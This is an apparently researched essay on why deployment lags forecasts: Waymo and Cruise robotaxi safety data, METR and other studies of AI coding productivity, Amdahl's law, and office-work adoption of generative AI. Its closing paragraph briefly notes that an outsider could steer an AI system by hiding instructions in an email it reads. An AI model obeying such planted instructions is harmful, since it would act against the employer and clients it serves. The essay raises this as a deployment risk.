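Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. They were right about testing, but Waymo's commercial service now drives 6 million miles a week, enough to cover the 275 million miles in their test in under a year. Its running total must have passed that mark in July 2026. Waymo still does not meet the test, which also requires that nobody die in any crash involving the fleet, whoever is at fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another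 car died. The benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's driving because it covers all American roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, a team at Waymo, compared the company's first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023, with police records of human crashes in the same cities. In the published version, Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower. The team's newest peer-reviewed comparison, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, its results include 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections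 and 92% fewer with pedestrians.

Waymo has since applied the same method to its 271.3 million miles. Human drivers covering that distance on the same streets would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had about 3. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, against an expected 169, and these make up almost half of all their injury crashes.

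The company's employees did this work, but they publish the crash list so that others can repeat it. Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every driverless operator that reports to the federal government. This comparison needs no mileage figures, but it cannot show how often the cars crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims against Waymo were 92% lower than for the average human-driven vehicle and 90% lower than for recent models with modern safety features. The comparison with recent models makes it less likely that Waymo looks good only because the average includes many old cars.

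The comparison also leaves out freeways, includes no city with much snow, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Its human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it can't show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober person. Many Waymo cars also drive empty, so a crash can't injure anyone inside them. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on having passengers, have fallen by a similar amount.

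Perhaps the most important limit of crash rates is that they leave out failures that hurt nobody. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. There were no injuries or collisions. California nevertheless banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). A company therefore has to meet more than one safety threshold, and crash statistics cover only some of them.

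### How one accident ended Cruise

In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise to sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, had told investors in 2017 that it would launch robotaxis at scale in 2019.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull over, so it dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

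Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the accident, but did not tell them about the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to show the whole video without explaining it, and that a bad internet connection may have interrupted it. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December, and a year later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Cruise also admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators.

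The accident exposed a missing capability, since the car did not detect a person beneath it. Cruise could fix that fault, and recalled its 950 cars to change the software, but regaining the confidence of the officials whose permission it needed was much harder. When Waymo had troubles in 2026, by comparison, the same agency restricted only its freeway driving, and Waymo went on serving city streets. It is impossible to know whether candour would have saved Cruise, which was losing billions of dollars and had a strong competitor. But any forecast for Cruise made in August 2023 needed to allow for the chance that the events of a single night would stop the programme, which a growth curve does not do.

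### Missing capability or friction?

For most of the period these forecasts covered, the capability did not yet exist, so friction could not have delayed its deployment. Musk's million robotaxis needed software that could drive ordinary Teslas without supervision. Tesla did not have that software in 2020, and no permit would have made up for the lack of it. Ford gave up on Argo after deciding that profitable self-driving cars at scale were still a long way off.

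October 2023 is a reasonable date for when Waymo became capable of driving reliably on city streets, because by then it had driven enough miles to show a much lower injury rate than human drivers. It had some of that capability earlier, since its Phoenix service had already run for three years. If Brin's promise meant a reliable service in ordinary cities by 2017, the first six years of delay were mostly due to missing capability. The slow spread since then is due more to friction, because the company has had to obtain cars, permits and depots city by city.

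The division is not clean, though, because a gap in capability on freeways is holding back a service that works well on other roads. Freeway driving was still missing in 2023. Waymo began it in California in November 2025, paused it in May 2026 after trouble with construction zones, resumed it in July and paused it again in November, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The safety expert Philip Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, thinks this matters most for trips to airports, which he considers a huge share of the value.

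Deployment friction also slows improvements in capability. If engineers learn about rare situations mainly from cars on the road, then a late permit or a shortage of cars delays the next version of the software as well as the service. This effect is probably weaker for software that developers can test on a computer, which is one reason to be careful about using self-driving cars as a reference class for such software.

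### Growth after the threshold

Waymo's service grew very quickly once its cars were safe enough to run without drivers in big cities. The figures below come from eWeek and InsideEVs, except for the last row, which gives FutureSearch's estimated range.

| Period | Paid rides a week | Growth per month | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to April 2025 | 10,000 to 250,000 | 15% | 10,000 |
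| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 6.5% | 23,000 |
| March to November 2026 | 500,000 to between 550,000 and 700,000 | 1% to 4% | 6,000 to 25,000 |

Deployment sped up after the threshold in the sense that Waymo added more than twice as many rides per month in the second period as in the first. But the percentage growth rate fell in each period, so projections based on the first rate soon proved too high. In 2025, eWeek projected from the 25-fold growth that Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026, but it reached only half that. In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said she expected a million within the year, according to Sherwood News. FutureSearch now expects Waymo to report about 650,000 rides a week early in 2027, with less than a 10% chance of a figure above 880,000.

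California's official data support the slower estimate. Waymo gave 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April. Hubbard links a dip in July and August to the freeway pause.

Mileage has grown faster than rides. The totals in EVMagz and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) imply that Waymo's cars drove about 2.4 million miles a week in the summer of 2025, and by late November 2026 they were driving 6 million. In California, most of the miles added in the third quarter were driven without passengers. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo was preparing to serve new areas. If demand is the reason, growth is now limited by how many people want a ride at the current price rather than by what the cars can do, and better driving software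 would do little to increase it.

At 6 million miles a week, Waymo accounts for only about 0.01% of the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. If it doubled its mileage every year, it would take almost seven years to reach 1%.

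## Software development and the forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". Software development has unusually little deployment friction. Code is digital and reaches its users over the internet, whereas Waymo needs cars, depots and permits in every new city. A computer can run a program and test the result in seconds. Developers can also install an AI tool themselves, often without asking anyone. New AI capabilities should therefore be more likely to have quick effects in software than elsewhere.

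In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei also said that programmers would still specify what a program is for, make the main design decisions, fit new code to other people's code and judge whether a design was secure. He expected programmers to become more productive while these tasks remained, though he thought AI would eventually take them over too. Fortune (2025) mentioned some of these tasks, but only after reporting that the predicted change could eliminate thousands of jobs.

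### Lines of code, tasks and jobs

The forecast's deadline was September 2025. In early 2026 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had come true "at least at some places", namely at Anthropic and among many users of its models. Spotify made a similar claim in February 2026, saying that developers there had not written a line of code since December.

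The forecast that AI would write 90% of code was about right for the keenest adopters but too early for everyone else. Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work, reported in March 2026 that 64% of companies produced most of their code with AI assistance, according to TechRadar's *AI coding tools are now the default*. So six months after the forecast's deadline, more than a third of companies had not passed even 50%, although "with AI assistance" is a looser test than "written by AI".

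Amodei told Patel that AI writing 90% of lines of code was "a very weak criterion", and that people had wrongly taken him to mean that 90% of software engineers would become unnecessary. He described several steps between the two. AI first writes 90% of the lines, then all of them. Next it does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos, and later all of today's tasks. Even then, he said, engineers could find new work at a higher level, such as managing the AI. He does expect demand for engineers to fall by 90%, but later than all of these steps.

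Patel objected that the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. Compilers, which translate a developer's code into machine instructions, have long written all the code that computers run. Amodei agreed, and guessed that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

### METR's trials of working speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was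 allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, which made the result easier to interpret than those of earlier field studies. Those studies counted lines of code or completed tasks, and AI can raise both counts without raising productivity, by making code wordier or splitting one task into several.

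For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the study they believed they had needed 80 minutes, but they had actually needed 119. Outside experts also wrongly predicted that AI would save time, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

The sixteen developers were a small and unusual sample. They knew their code very well, their projects had strict standards, and only 44% had used Cursor before. In an earlier experiment, developers with AI wrote a simple web server from scratch 56% faster, but few professionals spend most of their time on tasks like that. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that many of the causes were specific to this setting and that later models might well speed up the same developers.

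METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The table gives the results from METR (2026).

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

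Neither of the later intervals excludes zero. METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures show, because the people and tasks that gain most had dropped out of the experiment. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

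A trial could greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, but if the developer submits only the nine small tasks, the trial finds a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers whatever they thought of AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. (An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding the right files, editing them and running tests.) In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks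 where the developers had predicted a large saving. This fits METR's explanation, but it can't show how large the missing gain is, because the tasks that developers held back are not in the data.

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who had answered between February and April. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and about the value of the work. The two can differ a lot. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Under one of these wordings, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

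These levels deserve some suspicion. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also remembered AI as already helping them in March 2025, during the months when the trial measured a slowdown, although the trial covered different people doing different work.

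### Code that passes its tests but is not accepted

One reason coding benchmarks made AI look more useful than it was in the first trial is that they test only part of what a project needs. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people review before somebody merges it into the main version. METR (2025) checked agents' pull requests by hand for missing tests, missing documentation, bad formatting and other poor-quality code, as well as for code that didn't work. Automated tests mainly catch code that doesn't work.

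METR (2026) later measured the gap on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects in which automated tests decide whether a model's solution is correct. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for three of these projects and 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR scaled its scores to count 68% as 100%. A model whose solutions they accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%.

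Even on this generous scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their solutions than when automated tests did. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The kind of failure changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus got barely more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now over style rather than failed tests.

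METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt each, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. But each further attempt takes more of a maintainer's time, which adds to the work of integration. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of rejected work may well be lower now. Benchmarks can also underestimate models. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular change can reject a valid solution that works differently, though METR found only one such case among 27 problems it checked.

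Accepted code still has to reach users. Build systems test each change together with the rest of the program, security staff look for weaknesses, and somebody has to approve the release and deal with whatever breaks afterwards. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, but that verification, review and security did, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that in a GitLab survey of 1,528 people who build, secure and run software, 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab has an interest in that answer because it sells software for these later steps, but Fung's employer sells the tool that writes the code.

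### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer science for how much a whole process gains when only part of it becomes faster:

Overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of total time that the improved part used to take, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes five times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.06) ≈ 1.32, so a project that used to take 100 hours now takes 76. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 70 hours would remain and the speedup would be only 1.43.

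The answer changes as AI takes on more steps. As an invented example, suppose the 100 hours consist of 30 for coding, 15 for testing, 15 for review, 10 for security checks and release, and 30 for deciding what to build and coordinating with other people.

| Steps that become five times faster | Hours for the project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 76 | 1.32 |
| Coding and testing | 64 | 1.56 |
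| Coding, testing and review | 52 | 1.92 |
| Coding, testing, review, security and release | 44 | 2.27 |
| All steps | 20 | 5.00 |

The gains in speed grow toward the end. Faster testing and faster review each save 12 hours, but review raises the speedup by more because fewer hours are left by then. Speeding up the last 30 hours has the largest effect, taking the project from 2.27 to 5 times as fast. A forecast, based on the first row alone, that AI would always have small effects on software would be badly wrong if AI later became able to do the remaining work.

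The steps also affect one another. If faster coding produces so much more code that review takes 50% longer, the project in the first row needs 83.5 hours and the speedup falls to 1.20, the top of Amodei's guess of a 15% to 20% total speedup. If coding made up 30% of the work and nothing else changed, his figure would mean that coding had become only about twice as fast, even at a company where AI wrote 90% of the lines. That is plausible if writing instructions and checking the AI's code took up much of the time people saved on typing.

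Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. It doesn't account for developers who may review one agent's code while another agent writes, or for projects that nobody would have started before coding became easier.

How far down the table the industry can get depends heavily on code review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can already replace human reviewers, partly because the best SWE-bench scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. Those scores are weak support, because METR's maintainers rejected about half of the solutions that passed a version of the same benchmark. A better test would be whether more faults reach users at companies that let agents approve code.

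### Finished software in 2026

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain in coding remains at the end of the process. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind of tool. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version published for users.

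| Type of tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Agents that work alone on an assigned task | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not measured |

Together, the tools increased commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Wordy AI code cannot explain this gap, though it may inflate the count of lines. Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages of development, so the two have to grow together, much as Amdahl's law assumes. But they find that the newer agents raised pull requests by far more than faster coding alone would predict, which suggests that AI had begun to help with later steps.

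Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and some may do so just as a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their earlier activity to limit this problem, and found much smaller effects when they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. Their data come mostly from public projects, so they are weaker evidence about software that companies write for internal use.

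The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more mildly in Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the stores, and a growing share of them have almost no users. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people need longer to discover them, a delay that better coding tools would not shorten.

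A study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, which appeared in October 2026, used Jellyfish's records from 2021 to March 2026 to examine more than 700 software companies with over 700,000 employees. After a company introduced agents, its lines of code rose 30%, its commits 20% and its pull requests 23%, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). These increases are much smaller than those on GitHub, probably because a company's average includes many people who rarely use an agent.

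Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant change in how fast the companies completed tasks or major features. The tasks had not become larger or more complex, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, but slower code review explains much of the result. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and reviewers wrote 35% more comments on each request. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used AI for some review, but it wrote only 23% of the comments.

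The extra review may have kept quality up. According to Jellyfish's summary, an early version of the Harvard study found no apparent loss of code quality. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, likewise found no sign so far of the maintenance problems that many developers feared. But relative to the same baseline, the odds that developers would later undo a merged change were 50% lower for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. An average over all "AI-written code" would hide these differences between agents, and a company that picks a good agent may need less review than the Harvard figures suggest.

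Chen and Stratton think the bottleneck could shrink if AI code improves enough to need less checking, but they saw no such improvement up to March 2026. Their data don't cover the effects of newer models since then, and many of the companies were still working out how to use agents. They also looked for effects on jobs, the last step on Amodei's list, and found that the share of employees who review code had risen by 14%, while total employment at the companies had not changed significantly.

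## Office work: what firms did with generative AI, and why effects lagged ability

Coding tools had not changed total employment at software companies by March 2026. Most office work is harder to automate than coding in that no automatic test can show whether a market report or a letter to a client is good. In other respects it looks just as easy, since the documents are already digital and anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. Forecasts of AI's effect on offices have often started from estimates of exposure.

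### What exposure measures

The best-known estimate comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They used O*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into some 19,000 tasks. For each task they asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time a worker needs, with no loss of quality. People familiar with language models rated the tasks, and so did GPT-4. A task counted as directly exposed if an ordinary chatbot would be enough. It counted as partly exposed if somebody would first have to build extra software around the model, for instance to search a company's own files. One version of their index gives such tasks half weight:

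Exposure of an occupation = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share exposed only with extra software

Suppose a hypothetical clerk has 20 tasks, of which four are directly exposed and eight would be exposed only with extra software. Counting those eight at half weight, the clerk's exposure is 20% + ½ × 40% = 40%. It would be 20% without the software and 60% if the software already existed.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and that 19% had jobs in which at least half were. A chatbot alone could greatly speed up about 15% of all tasks, compared with 47% to 56% when software was built on top of it. By their estimate, most of the potential in 2023 depended on integration work that still had to be done.

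The 19% measures exposure, not expected job losses. An exposed task takes half as long, but somebody may still have to do it. The index also includes no prices, laws or dates, and it doesn't show whether customers would buy more of a service that became cheaper. Eloundou and colleagues said they were not predicting when anyone would adopt the technology. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, likewise criticizes exposure measures in general for assessing whether automation is feasible but not how likely or how fast it is. The results also depend heavily on where a researcher sets the threshold. The review puts the share of jobs in high-income countries with high exposure at only 5.5%.

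### Counting firms and counting workers

Adoption is hard to measure. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses of all sizes, from a sample of about 1.2 million. In late April 2026, 19.8% of them had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks, and 23.0% expected to be using it within six months. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, point out that the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had previously asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, and the last figure under that wording was 10%. Part of the apparent doubling over six months therefore comes from the change in wording.

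Yu and colleagues studied much larger companies. They extracted the passages about AI from annual reports to the US financial regulator and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). In 2025, 11% of S&P 500 companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means they used AI in production and stated what they expected from it financially. Two thirds of these were technology companies. The law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports, which discourages boasting, but a company can leave out uses it considers minor.

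Surveys of people show higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70% of the firms were using AI. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share two years before.

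| Figure | Who was counted | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, April 2026 | US firms of all sizes | Any business function, last two weeks | 19.8% |
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | US firms with 250 or more employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 35.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | S&P 500 companies | Production use or deeper, in annual reports | 21% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US employees | At work, at least a few times a year | 40% |
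| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Firms in four countries | Active use, according to an executive | About 70% |

Much of the gap between the adoption rates for firms and workers comes from what is being counted. Suppose there are 90 firms with five employees each and ten with 500 each. If nine of the small firms and six of the large ones use AI, 15% of firms use it, but those firms employ 3,045 of the 5,450 workers, or 56%. Most American businesses are small, so a count of firms mainly describes small businesses, while a count of workers gives large employers more weight. Employees may also use private accounts that their employers don't know about, and Gallup would count someone who asks a chatbot one question in March and another in September as a user. The worker surveys are the better source for forecasting how many people have tried AI at work. The annual reports come closer to measuring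 changes in how companies operate, and they give the lowest figure for large companies.

### Fast growth in use, little change in pay or jobs

Adoption rates don't measure how much of the work AI does. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined this directly using records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. OpenAI's staff and paid contractors wrote the study, which covers organisations that signed up between January 2024 and March 2026. Its analysis of who used ChatGPT Enterprise draws on about 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, all from six months after each organisation signed up. Its analysis of what they used it for draws on about 8.7 million messages from 973 of these organisations. Software sorted these messages into tasks so that no researcher had to read them.

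The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had joined by June 2025, it grew almost fourfold, so about half of the total increase came from existing customers using the product more. The most common uses were writing, communication and summarising information. People early in their careers sent many more messages than senior staff. The American public companies among the customers were larger than others and spent more on research, so the customers were not typical. More text does not necessarily mean more useful work, because a newer model may give longer answers.

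Growth in use had little visible effect on pay in the best study of workers so far. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, law, teaching and customer support, at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records and compared changes in earnings and hours between users and non-users, and between workplaces that did and didn't encourage chatbots. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

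Part of the explanation is that users saved only about 3% of their working time, a little over an hour a week. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report far larger gains from experiments, typically 20% to 60% in controlled settings and 15% to 30% in real workplaces. These figures are compatible, since a chatbot that saves a quarter of the time on work that fills an eighth of the week saves about 3% of the week. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, which make up only part of most office jobs.

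The Danish result is a limited guide to late 2026. The surveys predate agents that can carry out long tasks, and the time savings are the workers' own estimates, which METR's trials of developers showed can be badly wrong. Comparing users with non-users also misses anything that affects both, such as a firm's decision to stop hiring beginners. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite American evidence of a 13% drop in hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds at companies that adopted AI. An effect on newcomers could therefore appear well before any effect on people who already have jobs.

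More than 80% of the firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but average use was an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Yu and colleagues also found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee in the S&P 500.

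### Call centres

If AI soon reduces employment in any office job, call centre work is a likely candidate. It is almost all language, and many answers follow a script. Employers have years of recorded calls to learn from and already measure every worker's output. In most cases, no law requires a licensed person to answer.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour. At that rate, an employer could handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87).

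Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that the number of call centre workers worldwide has fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The shortfall against trend is probably larger, because the industry had been growing for more than ten years. If employment would otherwise have kept growing by 2% a year (a rate chosen for illustration), it is now about 10% below trend. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

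By contrast, contact centre and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The Philippines is one of the main countries to which Western companies outsource their calls.

Both figures can be right. Business process firms also do bookkeeping, medical records and other back-office work, so they can grow while their call centres shrink. To save money, companies may also automate some calls and move others from expensive countries to the Philippines, which would raise the Philippine total while the world total fell. The association's figure also stops at the end of 2025. Neither source is ideal. An industry association wants to reassure clients and recruits, and a fall that coincides with chatbots could also come from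 better websites or from cuts after pandemic-era hiring.

The decline is small compared with what chatbots can do in a demonstration, partly because they take the easy calls. Suppose half of all calls are simple and last three minutes, while the other half last nine. A chatbot that handles every simple call deals with 50% of the calls but only 25% of the work. The remaining calls need judgement, access to several systems or authority to give a refund. Employers can give software that authority only if they trust it not to refund the wrong people.

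### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Many discussions of AI's slow effects cite a finding that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The finding comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The report drew on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. None of these is a random sample of companies or pilots.

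Most of the organisations in the 95% counted as failures never ran a pilot. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated a custom-built AI tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production, which implies that a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved modest amounts of time would not count. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the report put successful implementation at about 40%. The project behind the report also develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it has some interest in concluding that existing tools are inadequate. The 95% figure is compatible with slow integration, poor tools and ordinary caution about buying software, so it does not help to decide between them.

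### Friction or missing ability?

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the gap between test scores and economic effects mainly to slow-moving organisations and institutions. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls this kind of explanation "cope", a comforting excuse. He thinks the models can't do most of the work. Borrowing an argument from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, he points to skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants, who join an economy immediately. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge jobs completely, could join it the same way.

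Patel adds that AI should be easier to bring into a company than a person. It could read the company's files and messages in minutes, and copies could share what they learned. Hiring a stranger is risky, but an employer satisfied with one copy could add more identical copies. Companies hire people all the time despite the trouble, so if they haven't given most office jobs to AI, it must lack something they need. Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job.

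His argument is valid for AGI. If AGI would spread quickly and nothing has spread that quickly, then nobody has AGI. But hardly anyone in this dispute thinks AGI already exists. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel in early 2026 that he didn't believe "we're basically at AGI". Byrnes was also writing about future systems. In the discussion under *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai* (Byrnes, 2025), he says that AGI "is not labor automation, it's something entirely new".

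Today's models may still have less effect than their abilities allow. A model that does 40% of an accountant's tasks well cannot fill an accountant's vacancy as an immigrant accountant could, so somebody has to split the job, decide who checks what and find something for the accountant to do with the time saved. This is the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Partial ability creates friction that complete ability would avoid, so limited ability and slow deployment are less opposed as explanations than they sound.

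The premise that employers absorb new people quickly is roughly true, with exceptions. A skilled surgeon who moves to another country often can't operate there for years because they lack a licence. Patel himself says new employees are often not very useful for the first few months. Still, a few months is short compared with the decades factories took to reorganise around electric motors.

A weaker premise is that an AI would face the same conditions as a new employee. An employee signs a contract, can be dismissed or sued, and usually gets access only to what the job requires. Few companies would let a new recruit read every file and message in the first week, which is the advantage Patel claims for AI. With an AI system, the company also has to ask where its clients' data goes and who pays for mistakes. An outsider may be able to steer the system by hiding instructions in an email that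 it reads. Copies of the system are all likely to make the same mistake, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. When the supplier releases a new version, the employer has to check the system again.

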